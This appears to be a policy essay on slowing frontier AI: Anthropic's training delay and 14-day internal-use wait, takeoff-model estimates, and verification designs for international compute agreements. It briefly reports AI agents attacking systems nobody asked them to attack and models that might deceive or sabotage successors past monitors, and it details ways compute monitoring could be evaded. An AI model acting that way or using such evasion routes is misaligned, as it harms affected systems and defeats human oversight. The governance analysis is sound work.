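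An auditor checking the 14-day wait would need to know when it began. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) suggests that a developer send an auditor a hash, a short fingerprint computed from a model's exact weights that identifies the model without revealing it. The developer could then use that version only for safety testing until a set number of days had passed. The auditor would still have to check that no researcher used the model early. Lifland (2026) argues in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* that this requires a reliable account of the company's computing, since forbidden work could otherwise run on unmonitored chips.

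### How research continues without the big run

Dean and Larsen point out that a limit slows AI development only if it reduces an input or makes developers use their inputs less efficiently. Developers need compute for training and experiments, and labour, which now comes partly from AI systems. Anthropic's delay withholds compute from one large training run for six weeks. Meanwhile, the company can use the same chips to test new algorithms, give its existing models more reinforcement learning or serve customers.

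Existing models also do a growing share of the research. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its previous pace, and that faster growth in training compute did not explain the speedup. It tentatively credited about 80% of the speedup to help from AI. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the estimated speedup ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analysed the tests, and fell to 1.4 times when METR included other companies' models. Even the low figures mean that a company can make progress during a pause with the models it already has.

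Moving 100 researchers to alignment may therefore slow Anthropic more than the delay does, because it takes away their labour for as long as they stay there. But if AI systems can take over some of their former work, the loss will be smaller than 100 researchers' worth of labour.

Anthropic would have done most of the research during the pause anyway, so little of it counts as displacement. Only the extra work done on chips that would otherwise have been used for pretraining counts, and outsiders cannot measure that without a breakdown of the company's computing. The pretraining run itself has mostly just shifted from November to January.

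### Stored-up progress

The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, worries that a company may quickly return to something close to its earlier path once a limit ends. If researchers keep finding better algorithms but cannot use them in a large training run, the unused improvements pile up, and the company can apply them all together when training resumes. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) call this buildup an algorithmic overhang in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*.

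If a company's algorithms improve by 5% during a six-week pause, the model it trains with them afterwards will be stronger than the one it would have trained without the pause. The company gets the model later, but the higher quality makes up for part of the delay.

Stored-up algorithms also create a risk during the pause, because someone may leak or steal them. Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, points out that thieves could use a company's algorithms to do harm even if the company never built a dangerous model. Anthropic is using the delay to protect its weights, but this only partly protects its algorithms, because a researcher may be able to explain a good algorithmic idea in a conversation, without copying enormous files like the weights.

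An overhang does not always lead to a burst of progress. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* argues that a limit on training compute causes faster progress later only if two conditions hold: the limit ends suddenly or someone evades it, and progress can then catch up to where it would have been without the limit. Both probably hold for Anthropic's delay, which will end suddenly when the run begins and should leave only six weeks of improvements to absorb. A limit that governments lifted gradually might never cause such a burst.

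The delay would still have value even if progress later caught up completely. Larsen and colleagues think an overhang does net harm only if the faster progress later outweighs the benefit of the time gained. They also concede that almost every way of slowing AI creates some kind of overhang. A 14-day wait creates one too, because researchers suddenly get a better model when it ends.

### What the delays are worth in days

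The AI Futures Project has a computer model of "takeoff", the period in which AI systems take over AI research and keep speeding it up. Lifland (2026) used it in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* to estimate the effects of Anthropic's steps. Gould and Bostock (2026) separately analyzed the waiting period with the same model in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*. They measured the delay to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, whereas Lifland used earlier milestones.

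| Measure | Milestone | Modelled delay | Analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| One six-week pretraining delay | Dangerous capabilities | 2–3 days | Lifland |
| 14-day wait for every new model | AI that fully automates AI research | About 2 weeks | Lifland |
| 14-day wait for every new model | AI that can do nearly all white-collar work | About 4 weeks | Lifland |
| 14-day wait for every new model | Superintelligence | 37 days | Gould and Bostock |
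| 60-day wait for every new model | Superintelligence | 126 days | Gould and Bostock |
| 60- to 90-day wait for every new model | AI that fully automates AI research | About 2 months | Lifland |
| 60- to 90-day wait for every new model | AI that can do nearly all white-collar work | 3.5–5 months | Lifland |

In this model, Anthropic recovers about 39 or 40 of the 42 days it loses by delaying pretraining. Lifland thinks the true delay is slightly longer than in the model.

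The wait has a larger effect because it applies again and again. Suppose research goes s times as fast with a new model as with the previous one, and the company has to wait w days before using it. During the wait, the researchers still do work that would have taken them w/s days with the new model. The time they lose is

w − w/s = w(1 − 1/s)

If the new model makes research 20% faster, a 14-day wait sets research back 2.3 days, or 23 days over ten such models. If each new model doubles the speed of research, each wait sets it back 7 days, or 70 days over ten models. The wait therefore slows research most when AI is speeding it up fastest, which is when extra time to test a model is most valuable. By the same formula, getting one model six weeks late at a 20% gain would cause a one-time delay of 7 days, before counting any catch-up from stored algorithms.

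The formula also explains why a wait gains so much less time than one might expect. Research continues during the wait because researchers keep using the last model they were allowed to use, which is only slightly behind. Gould and Bostock give this as the reason for their result, and conclude that Amodei's proposals would not provide the "extra year or two" hoped for in the September essay.

Lifland's estimates for the 60- to 90-day wait assume that it starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model, which Lifland calls generous. The 14-day figures assume that the wait stays in place throughout takeoff, but Anthropic has adopted it only as an experiment.

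The two analyses also agree partly because they use the same model, so neither independently confirms the other. The model assumes that progress in AI does not affect the growth of computing power, and that AI systems rapidly get better at "research taste", the judgement of which experiments are worth running. *AI Takeoff* (ronbodkin, 2026) describes a variant that splits research taste into two skills: finding small experiments whose results hold up at full scale, and knowing whether a better test score reflects anything of real value. The second is much harder to learn because it is hard to measure. The variant predicts AI that can do nearly all white-collar work in June 2027 if both skills improve as fast as the AI Futures Project assumes, and in February 2029 if the second improves at a sixth of that rate.

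The model's dates can move by 20 months, so they are too imprecise to distinguish a delay of two days from one of ten. Comparisons between policies are more reliable than the dates, since the same errors affect every run. The finding that a repeated wait matters more than a single pause follows from the arithmetic above, so it does not depend on fine details of the model.

### The case for a short delay

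In September, Amodei gave two main reasons for slowing down. First, AI had been advancing much faster since the summer, mostly because it was helping to build its successors. Second, in what he calls the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident, a swarm of AI agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. The damage was small, but he feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over much of the internet.

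Amodei thinks a pause would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about deception or loss of control. Current models show these problems, so researchers can use extra time to study them. On this view, a delay's value depends on how researchers use it as well as how long it postpones dangerous AI. If Anthropic secures its weights before training a model worth stealing, the delay will have done some good even if later models arrive on schedule.

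Amodei also calls six weeks "very substantial", because American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. Six weeks is roughly an eighth to a quarter of that lead over China. A customer choosing a product in the spring will notice if Anthropic's new model is six weeks late. If customers move to a rival that did not pause, some of the revenue for future development will go with them. The estimate of two or three days refers to the delay in the date on which AI becomes dangerous, which depends more on the research that continued at Anthropic and its competitors.

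The delay may still influence those rivals. Amodei describes a "Race to the Top", in which one company's safety practices put pressure on others. He says that when Anthropic's recruits tell the companies they turned down which practice persuaded them, those companies become much more interested in it. Once one developer has postponed a flagship model for safety reasons, it is also harder for others to argue that no company could realistically do so. But the evidence for this mechanism comes from Amodei, who heads the company that benefits from it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic also induces others to race towards superintelligence.

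Amodei rejects a complete stop as "infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first and the world would lose its benefits. Lifland would rather pause AI research as soon as possible and try to negotiate a slowdown with China, and would resume only if the talks failed. They differ because they disagree about how long it will take to make superintelligent AI safe. Lifland thinks it will take many years, far longer than the American lead, so a slowdown in one country would not be enough. If Amodei is right that a year or two would greatly reduce the risk, American companies might be able to take that time without China's agreement, though Anthropic's present steps would provide only a small part of it.

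### Which laws reach an unreleased model

Anthropic's release pause affects its customers but does not stop its own staff from using a new model. Many government rules have the same gap. The EU's AI Act exempts research and development on a model before it reaches the market. A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the compute threshold, so regulators may hear about it early, but the main duties begin only at release.

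The American government has also focused on release. Fortune (2026) reported in July that the Trump administration had spent two months restricting frontier models with few rules and little transparency. Anthropic suspended Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for several weeks to comply with export controls, and OpenAI had to release GPT-5.6 more slowly, with different levels of restricted access. These measures controlled who could access a model but not what its developer could use it for.

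California's SB 53 covers more of what happens inside the companies. It requires large developers to explain in their published safety frameworks how they manage catastrophic risks from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight. They also send the state risk assessments specifically about internal use, but the law exempts these from public-records requests. The more detailed transparency report is due only when a developer releases a model. The law applies only to models above a compute threshold, which many of this year's Claude models may not have reached.

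The revenue test leaves another gap. SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both set a $500 million minimum, which Lawfare describes as a way to protect smaller laboratories from undue burdens. But a developer could raise billions from investors, train a very capable model and use it only for research. It would have no revenue, so it would escape most of California's requirements, including those on internal use. The test therefore slightly favours the kind of company that outsiders find hardest to monitor, though investors have other, much stronger reasons to fund one.

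Amodei wants federal legislation to cover internal work. Companies would have to assess the risks whenever they began training a new frontier model or using it internally, and the government could block either step. A waiting period of 60 to 90 days would become mandatory, and a qualified agency could extend it. Lifland supports the power to block internal use but expects disputes over the judgements, because the science of risk assessment is still poor.

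### What companies disclose about internal use

For now, the public learns about internal use mainly from the companies themselves. Anthropic published a risk report in August 2026 and gave METR a more detailed private version. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models Anthropic had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe. But METR thought it plausible that these models had crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. The public report alone gave much less evidence for that.

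Anthropic made another disclosure because American law requires a company selling shares to the public to describe the risks to investors. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, quotes Anthropic's warning in its filing that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for dramatic acceleration. The company defines this as overall progress twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much, with AI plausibly the cause. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in its investigation, thinks the public evidence shows that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. Financial regulation thus led Anthropic to disclose information about its internal research that most AI laws would not have required it to publish.

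### Stronger models behind closed doors

*Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models* (Patel, 2026) predicts that the gap between internal and public models will grow. Preparing a model for release takes time because the developer has to build filters, design products and deal with lawyers. It also has to train the model for tasks that do nothing for AI research, such as making presentations. A company racing to build the next model may decide that the revenue is not worth this effort, especially if each release provokes the public or the government. And when progress speeds up, even a constant three-month gap means a larger difference in capability.

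Patel would allow a company to use a model to build its successor only after the public had been able to use it for at least 90 days. Millions of users would then find problems that a small team had missed, and governments would know what the leading companies could do. Patel also thinks a model too dangerous for the public is too dangerous to use for building other models, because if a company's monitors cannot catch it helping someone make a biological weapon, they cannot be trusted to catch it sabotaging its successor.

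This reasoning is persuasive when a company doubts its model's alignment, since a model that might deceive its users could do more damage inside the company than outside. It is weaker when the danger comes from the users. Someone who wants to make a biological weapon is much more likely to be among millions of customers than among a company's employees. Anthropic says it has paused releases because of misuse, so it can keep using a model internally while it improves its filters without contradicting itself.

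The pause probably adds little to Anthropic's internal use of new models, because its researchers would have used them whether or not customers could. Its main drawback is that independent researchers and rival companies cannot test the models in the meantime. The 14-day wait doesn't make up for this, because from the fifteenth day Anthropic may use a new model to help build the next one, even if the public has to wait months for it. Anthropic could reduce this drawback by letting more outside testers use its unreleased models under supervision. It would lose some secrecy, but it would not have to offer the models to people who might misuse them.

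## Proposed agreements that try to cover the substitutes

Anthropic's delay held back one stage of development at one company while most of the research went on. Several groups have designed agreements that would limit more kinds of work or make hidden work easier to find. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would ban large training runs worldwide. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six ways to check compliance with whatever rules governments choose. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* recommends "Plan A", under which the United States and China would at first let monitored chips run existing models but not train new ones. Dean and Larsen propose capping the share of a company's compute used for capabilities research.

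| Design | Hidden chips | Training spread over small sites | Better algorithms | Inference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on large training runs | Registration, inspections, whistleblowers | Clusters above 16 H100-equivalents must register | Some research banned | Existing models may run |
| Six layers of checks | Intelligence, interviews, whistleblowers and others | Covered if it uses thousands of chips | Depends on the rule | Covered at large scale |
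| Inference only at first | Tracking of about 98.5% of chips | Blocked on monitored chips | Of no use for training on monitored chips | Allowed |
| Cap on capabilities research | Auditors look for unreported computing | Counts towards the cap | Slowed, because experiments count | Counts if it serves capabilities research |

### A treaty against large training runs

Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute think that superintelligence built with anything like today's methods could cause human extinction. They want to stop progress towards it, for decades if necessary. Their draft treaty bans any training run above 10^24 FLOP, which is a tenth of the EU threshold and less than a third of what DeepSeek used for V3. Many people already have copies of larger models, so the draft also bans further training of existing models beyond 10^23 FLOP.

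Training runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need written approval from on-site American and Chinese inspectors. The inspectors would see the code and data and allow only training methods on an approved list. Covenant-72B, the largest public training run over the internet, would have needed their approval. Anyone could do smaller runs freely.

Owners would have 120 days to put every cluster above 16 H100-equivalents into a declared facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few individuals own that many. The limit also applies to memory, and it counts chips in different buildings together if fast links connect them. By the draft's figures, an unregistered cluster of 16 H100s would take a week to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24, so it would be hard to carry out a forbidden run on one.

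Monitors would look for the largest clusters first, because those could break the ban soonest. A cluster of 1,000 H100s needs about 12 days to reach 10^24 FLOP. Scher and colleagues want monitors to have found all clusters of that size by day 10, and expect the search for the smallest ones to take up to two years. They think intelligence services can probably locate sites with 10,000 chips, but it is unclear whether the services could find sites with 1,000, and sites with fewer than 100 may be quite difficult to find.

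The draft goes further than any existing rule in dealing with better algorithms. Scher and colleagues would restrict the research itself instead of regulating ever smaller clusters as training gets cheaper. They would ban or control work that makes general-purpose models more capable or cheaper to train, as well as work on distributed training and better AI chips. To check this, officials would interview researchers, track where they work and place auditors in some organisations. The leading companies employ roughly 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical to frontier models, so a government that gathered many of them for a secret project might attract attention.

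The draft treaty would cover most of the ways around a compute threshold, but it is out of date on inference. It lets owners keep running existing models because, in August 2025, these did not obviously seem capable enough to advance AI research much. A year later, METR tentatively attributed most of a doubling in Anthropic's pace to help from AI. If governments signed the treaty now, today's models would keep running in the declared data centres, and inspectors would have to check that nobody used them for forbidden research. Scher and colleagues accept that once models can automate much of AI development, a treaty has to control inference as well as training, and that this would require more invasive checks.

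Another weakness is that the United States and China could each veto inspections of their own territory. A country could request a "challenge inspection" of a suspected site, and the host would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours. Officials could search vehicles leaving in the meantime, which would have helped the inspectors at Falluja. But each inspection needs the consent of an executive council whose only members at first are the United States and China. A veto would look suspicious, and both countries could still use their intelligence agencies. The International Atomic Energy Agency, by contrast, can ask to visit a site in Iran without Iran's vote.

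A treaty like this could also cause displacement before anyone signs it. Barnett warns that governments expecting a ban might stockpile chips to keep some outside the monitors' reach once it began. Long public negotiations would give them plenty of time to do this.

### Why tracking 98.5% of chips may not be enough

According to *AI Futures Project Releases Plan A* (2026), Plan A aims to track 98.5% of AI chips, but Scher and colleagues point out that the danger comes from the number of untracked chips rather than their share of the total.

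Suppose someone has 100,000 unregistered H100-equivalents, each performing 4 × 10^14 operations per second in practice, about 40% of its maximum. Together they would reach California's threshold of 10^26 FLOP in about 29 days and the treaty's limit of 10^24 FLOP in about seven hours. Scher and colleagues assume that chips would use less precise arithmetic and work about two and a half times as fast, which would cut the seven hours to under three.

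Suppliers have sold about 20 million H100-equivalents worldwide since 2022, according to the estimate used earlier for China's share. The 100,000 chips are only 0.5% of that. The world's stock is growing fast, so the same percentage leaves more chips untracked every year. The last row of the table below shows what would happen if the stock tripled.

| World stock | Share tracked | Untracked chips | Time to 10^24 FLOP | Time to 10^26 FLOP |
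|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 million | 99.9% | 20,000 | 35 hours | 145 days |
| 20 million | 99.5% | 100,000 | 7 hours | 29 days |
| 20 million | 98.5% | 300,000 | 2.3 hours | 10 days |
| 60 million | 98.5% | 900,000 | 46 minutes | 3 days |

These times assume that one owner controls all the untracked chips and can use them together, but many would belong to unconnected small businesses, universities and buyers of smuggled chips. Epoch AI's median estimate of 660,000 smuggled chips in China is more than six times the number in the example, but nobody knows how many of them a single project could gather. A secret project would also take much longer than its final run, because the developer would first need compute for experiments.

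A secret project's share of the world's compute matters to whether it could win a race. With 1.5%, it will probably stay behind law-abiding developers if they may train with millions of chips, but it could build the most capable model in the world if nobody else may train large models. A strict ban therefore needs better tracking than a slowdown does.

### Six layers of checks

Baker and colleagues, most of them at RAND, ask how governments could verify rules about large-scale AI, which they take to mean work that occupies thousands of chips for several months. They do not propose a particular limit. They divide the problem into two parts, much as nuclear inspectors in Iraq learned to. Monitors have to confirm that declared computing is what the operator says it is, and that there is no undeclared computing, either on known chips or in hidden data centres.

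Three of the six layers rely on equipment. Security features inside a chip could keep a record of its work. Network taps could copy the data passing between chips so that monitors can compare it with what the operator declared. Sensors could measure a data centre's power use to estimate how much computing it did. If the power readings imply 100 units of computing, but monitors rerun samples of the declared jobs and find that the jobs account for only 80, the operator has to explain the other 20.

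The remaining layers rely on people: whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence agencies. Governments could start using these soon. The technical layers need years of engineering, and Baker and colleagues expect that a determined state could get around them until that work is done.

A cheat would have to defeat all six layers to escape detection. If three independent checks each miss a violation half the time, all three will miss it only one time in eight. Baker and colleagues describe their layers as largely independent, which is easier to believe for declared data centres than for hidden ones. Hidden sites would have no network taps, so monitors would depend mostly on chip records, informants and intelligence. An operator might defeat all three by keeping its project small and its staff loyal.

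Baker and colleagues leave small-scale computing alone to avoid intruding on ordinary users. Their system would therefore not catch someone who asks a dangerous model a few questions, and it would catch fewer training runs as algorithms improve. They also warn that verifying compliance with a technical rule does not show that the rule serves its purpose, a problem that the 1972 missile freeze also had.

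### Letting chips run models but not train them

The AI Futures Project calls Plan A a recommendation rather than a prediction. In its scenario, the two governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. *AI Futures Project Releases Plan A* reports that the verification technology would take one or two years to develop, and that the plan assumes nobody could assemble enough untrackable computing power for about ten years.

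An agreement could start before that technology is ready by allowing only inference. If no training runs take place on the monitored chips, monitors do not have to decide which ones are acceptable. Businesses could keep using existing models, so this would cost the economy much less than switching the chips off.

One method is to apply Scher and Thiergart's suggested throttle to each rack, the cabinet that holds a group of chips. At 10 megabytes per second, which is ample for text, sending a full update to a trillion-parameter model, at one byte per parameter, would take about 28 hours, which is far too slow for ordinary training. But a developer using methods designed for slow links might shrink the update a hundredfold and send it in 17 minutes, so the throttle would slow training but might not stop it.

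Monitors could also require operators to erase the chips' memory regularly, which would destroy any training progress stored there. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* proposes doing this every few minutes, but current equipment is too slow. Dorey, in *Memory Wipes*, describes early tests by the engineering firm Amodo and estimates that fully wiping a system with Nvidia's GB200 chips would take about 24 hours, mostly because disks are slow to overwrite. Without the disks, it would take about 43 minutes. Operators could perhaps keep the disks elsewhere, but monitors would then have to watch those as well.

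A third method is to record what goes into and out of the chips and rerun a random sample on a separate computer. If the rerun gives a different result, the operator did something other than what it declared. The sample can be small. If monitors check a share p of all jobs, the chance that an operator gets away with n false ones is

(1 − p)^n

If one job in a thousand is checked, an operator that falsifies 1,000 jobs has a 37% chance of escaping detection, and one that falsifies 5,000 has a chance below 1%.

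A serious objection to relying on reruns is that they can't distinguish inference from training. They can show that the declared program produced the recorded output, but an honest rerun of a training program would also match. To tell that the program was inference, monitors could accept only approved models and software, or limit the data and computing that each job may use. Either seems feasible, but nobody has shown that it would work against a state with good engineers.

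The reruns also need a computer that both the developer and the monitors trust. If the monitors own it, it handles the developer's code and its customers' private messages. If the developer owns it, the monitors may not trust the results. A zero-knowledge proof, which shows mathematically that a statement is true without revealing anything else, could in principle solve this, but producing one currently takes vastly more computing than the job it verifies.

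The technology is therefore at the pilot stage. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* describes a system for taps and reruns that the company is building on one rack of Nvidia H200s, whereas a large data centre has thousands of racks. Rodriguez and Cox, summarising an interview about Plan A, list "inference-only retrofit kits" among the things engineers still need to build. The field is growing, though. Cankaya's *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector* reports that an early workshop on verifying AI treaties drew about 40 people, and *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026) reports that more than 100 researchers and engineers attended a broader meeting on AI verification in May.

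The argument for using imperfect tools is that they only have to work for a while. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* argues that frequent wipes or thorough reruns would probably make training infeasible with current algorithms, and that developers would need at least a year to find a way around them. Governments could use that year to build better tools. However, the estimate assumes that AI systems won't do rapid research, and they already do a good deal of research. Under an inference-only rule, they could keep doing it on the monitored chips, and someone with hidden chips could then use the results. Plan A would need to limit what models may work on, or its first stage could preserve much of the progress it is meant to stop.

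### Capping research instead of training runs

Dean and Larsen's cap deals with this problem more directly. The company would log the user, chip type and model for every job. AI systems and people would sort the jobs into categories, and an independent auditor would check the totals before the company published them.

The proposed definition of capabilities research covers training, experiments, data preparation, and internal inference that supports any of these. It also covers answers to customers if the company later trains on them. A company therefore could not avoid the cap by having a strong model produce training data for a weaker one. Researchers would also have less compute for testing new algorithms, so algorithms would improve more slowly and companies would have fewer unused improvements to apply when the cap ended.

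Dean and Larsen roughly estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, by about a year, though they say they are not very confident in any detail of the proposal. A year is far longer than the two or three days Lifland expects from Anthropic's delay, mainly because the cap would apply continuously and to nearly all the relevant work. Dean and Larsen doubt a year is enough to make superintelligence safe, and would use it to negotiate something like Plan A or a treaty ban.

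The auditing error of about 6% matters more under a low cap. If that means 6% of a company's total compute, a company that reported 15% might be using 21%, two-fifths more than the cap allows. That would weaken the cap but still leave most of the reduction it requires, since the company in the example starts at 66%.

A cap on the share of chips used for capabilities research also allows more research as companies buy more chips. Lowering the share from 66% to 15% cuts this research to a little under a quarter of what it was. Once a company has about 4.4 times as many chips, it can do as much as before, although it would have been doing far more without the cap. A limit on the absolute amount would avoid this, but companies would find it harder to accept.

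Hidden compute is a weakness here, as Lifland says it is for nearly every plan to slow AI. Work can also move between companies. One developer might use another's public model for its research, and the second developer would record this as serving a customer. Auditors could spot this only by comparing the companies' records. Cloud providers have the same problem when a training run is divided among them.

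The definition also counts safety research towards the cap if it makes models more capable, so this research would compete with ordinary capabilities research for a small amount of compute. A narrower definition would protect that work, but it would give companies a reason to relabel their experiments as safety research.

### How fear of spying could undo an agreement

All these designs need a great deal of information from the people they monitor. Daley argues that this need can create a need for still more information. He imagines an agreement in which the United States and China declare every training run above a certain size and monitor each other's large runs. To check a declaration, the monitors might want to know how many chips a data centre has, how they are connected and how heavily the operator uses them. They could also use these facts to work out how quickly a rival can mobilise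 its computing power and which sites support its intelligence services.

A government that fears spying will restrict what monitors see, so the monitors will have more doubts about whether it is complying. Officials and politicians who dislike the agreement can cite those doubts to demand stricter checks. Stricter checks require more access, which makes the fear of spying worse.

Better technology for analyzing records does not necessarily make an agreement easier. An AI system that is good at finding forbidden training in a set of records is also good at finding secrets in them. A government also has to consider what a rival could learn from the records years later with better systems. In Coe and Vaynman's terms, better analysis reduces the openness monitors need to verify compliance, but it also reduces how much openness the inspected side can safely accept. Whether an agreement becomes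 easier depends on which falls faster.

Daley's remedy is a form of verification that can separate evidence of compliance from all other information, a property he calls "filterability". For example, a sealed device might report only whether a run stayed below the agreed size. The inspected government should be able to check what the device collected, kept and sent. The missile sensor that the United States designed for the 1987 treaty worked on the same principle. Daley cites research that reduced leaks of other information in six narrow tasks, but he says nobody knows whether this would work for a whole agreement between hostile states. Filtering also would not stop those states' spies from combining the device's reports with information from elsewhere.

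Daley would also have a jointly trusted panel test claims that someone could evade the monitoring, using assumptions the parties had agreed on beforehand. Opponents could still object to an agreement, but they would find it harder to raise a new technical doubt each time negotiators settled the last one. For nuclear tests, an international group of scientists spent two decades trying out monitoring methods before governments agreed on a treaty. Governments negotiating over AI do not have two decades, so Daley suggests short rounds of joint testing that could begin unofficially.

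### A modest agreement on mutual warning

Daley thinks a weaker bargain is more plausible than a cap on capability. Each side would warn the other before large training runs and accept enough monitoring to make the warnings credible, but both could keep developing AI. Scher and colleagues include a similar step early in their path to a full treaty.

An agreement that counts large training runs without banning them gives developers less reason to hide. A company that may legally train a large model has little to gain from splitting the training among secret sites, unless it wants to conceal the run itself. The parties could also find out whether taps, registers and inspections work while a mistake would do less harm. Parties that cannot agree on how to count training runs are unlikely to agree on a ban.

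Mutual warning would not slow AI development by itself, and it would miss capability from inference or from runs below the reporting size. The warning would also have to come before a run starts, since a large cluster could finish a dangerous run in a few days. The leading country also has to want the agreement, and it may not if it expects a small advantage to become permanent, because telling its rival about each new model would then give away something valuable. Daley's bargain works best when neither side is sure that a lead would last.

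### Can anyone count AI?

Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, argue that negotiators are making a basic error by treating AI, a general-purpose technology, like weapons that can be counted and capped. The same model can draft a legal brief or a phishing campaign, and an inspector taking inventory would see no difference. They disclose that Anthropic's Claude largely wrote the section that makes this argument. They also expect China to cheat while American courts hold American companies to the rules. They would rather have the United States and its allies deny China chips, chipmaking tools and skilled workers.

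Dodge and Hochberg's first argument is strong against limits on how people use AI, for much the same reasons Vaynman and Volpe give. It is weaker against limits on large training runs, because monitors can count chips whatever the model is for. Their own policy also depends on being able to count chips, because the United States cannot deny China chips without tracking where they go. If smuggling makes chips too hard to count for a treaty, it weakens export controls too.

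Their worry about cheating is more serious. The Soviet biological weapons programme is a clear precedent, though the treaty it broke had no inspectors. Governments should therefore not sign a strict limit before they can verify it, and Baker and colleagues would accept this. Denying chips to China does nothing about risks from American models, so it cannot replace an agreement for anyone who thinks those risks are large.

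### The cost to privacy and research

Wide monitoring would affect many people who don't intend to build anything dangerous. Under the treaty draft, inspectors could see training data that includes medical and banking records, though the draft would require their access to be logged and forbid copying. Researchers in some fields would have to give interviews about their work, and governments would track their careers. It would be illegal to publish, fund or teach prohibited research. About 70,000 people attend the leading AI conferences, so the rules could reach far beyond the few hundred specialists who matter most.

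Scher and colleagues cite two American precedents for restricting knowledge. Since 1946, US law has treated information about nuclear weapons as secret from the moment anyone creates it, even a private citizen, and the courts have never settled whether this is constitutional. Until 1996, the United States also classed some cryptography as a munition, which held back its use by private companies. Both cases show that such controls are possible, but the cryptography controls are also a warning, because the same techniques now protect ordinary banking and messages.

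Baker and colleagues worry that verification could concentrate information and power in the hands of whoever runs it. They propose limiting verification to large-scale computing and requiring several parties to approve any enforcement, such as switching off another country's chips. Scher and colleagues reply that superintelligence would concentrate power far more than verification would. This is a good answer for people who share their view of the danger, but it will not persuade those who think superintelligence is distant or manageable.

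The designs differ a great deal in whom they burden. Dean and Larsen's logs would mostly burden a handful of rich companies, whereas the treaty would reach universities and individual researchers. But a narrow system may not stay narrow, because as algorithms improve, governments would have to choose between intruding on more computers or more researchers.

### Where governments stand

No government has accepted any of the four designs. Scher and colleagues say the political will for theirs does not exist, and Cankaya's workshop report says better verification probably won't create it while governments favour faster development.

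The Trump administration has described AI mainly as a race to win. Dodge and Hochberg quote Vice President Vance telling a Paris summit in February 2025 that he had come to talk about "AI opportunity" rather than safety. Since then the government has restricted the release of some frontier models and tightened its rules on rented chips, but it took both steps alone and did not promise to limit American training in return for limits on Chinese training.

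China has asked for more international cooperation, at least in public. In July 2025, Premier Li Qiang presented a plan for global AI governance and proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization. Dodge and Hochberg see this as an attempt to slow the leader and write rules that suit Beijing. Their suspicion is reasonable, since a country that is behind has more to gain from a slowdown. But the same motive could make China willing to accept real checks, and asking for them would test whether it is.

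Britain made the newest proposal on 30 November 2026, when the Prime Minister's Office published *We need to draw a line in the sand*. In it, Andy Burnham called on countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. Britain will use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses. Nothing announced so far would cap training or register chips, so the compact is closer to Daley's modest agreement than to a treaty ban. Its value for verification will depend on who carries out the independent checks and whether they can see models that companies use only internally. Burnham has indicated that international principles should come before a British AI law, so binding rules will probably not come soon.
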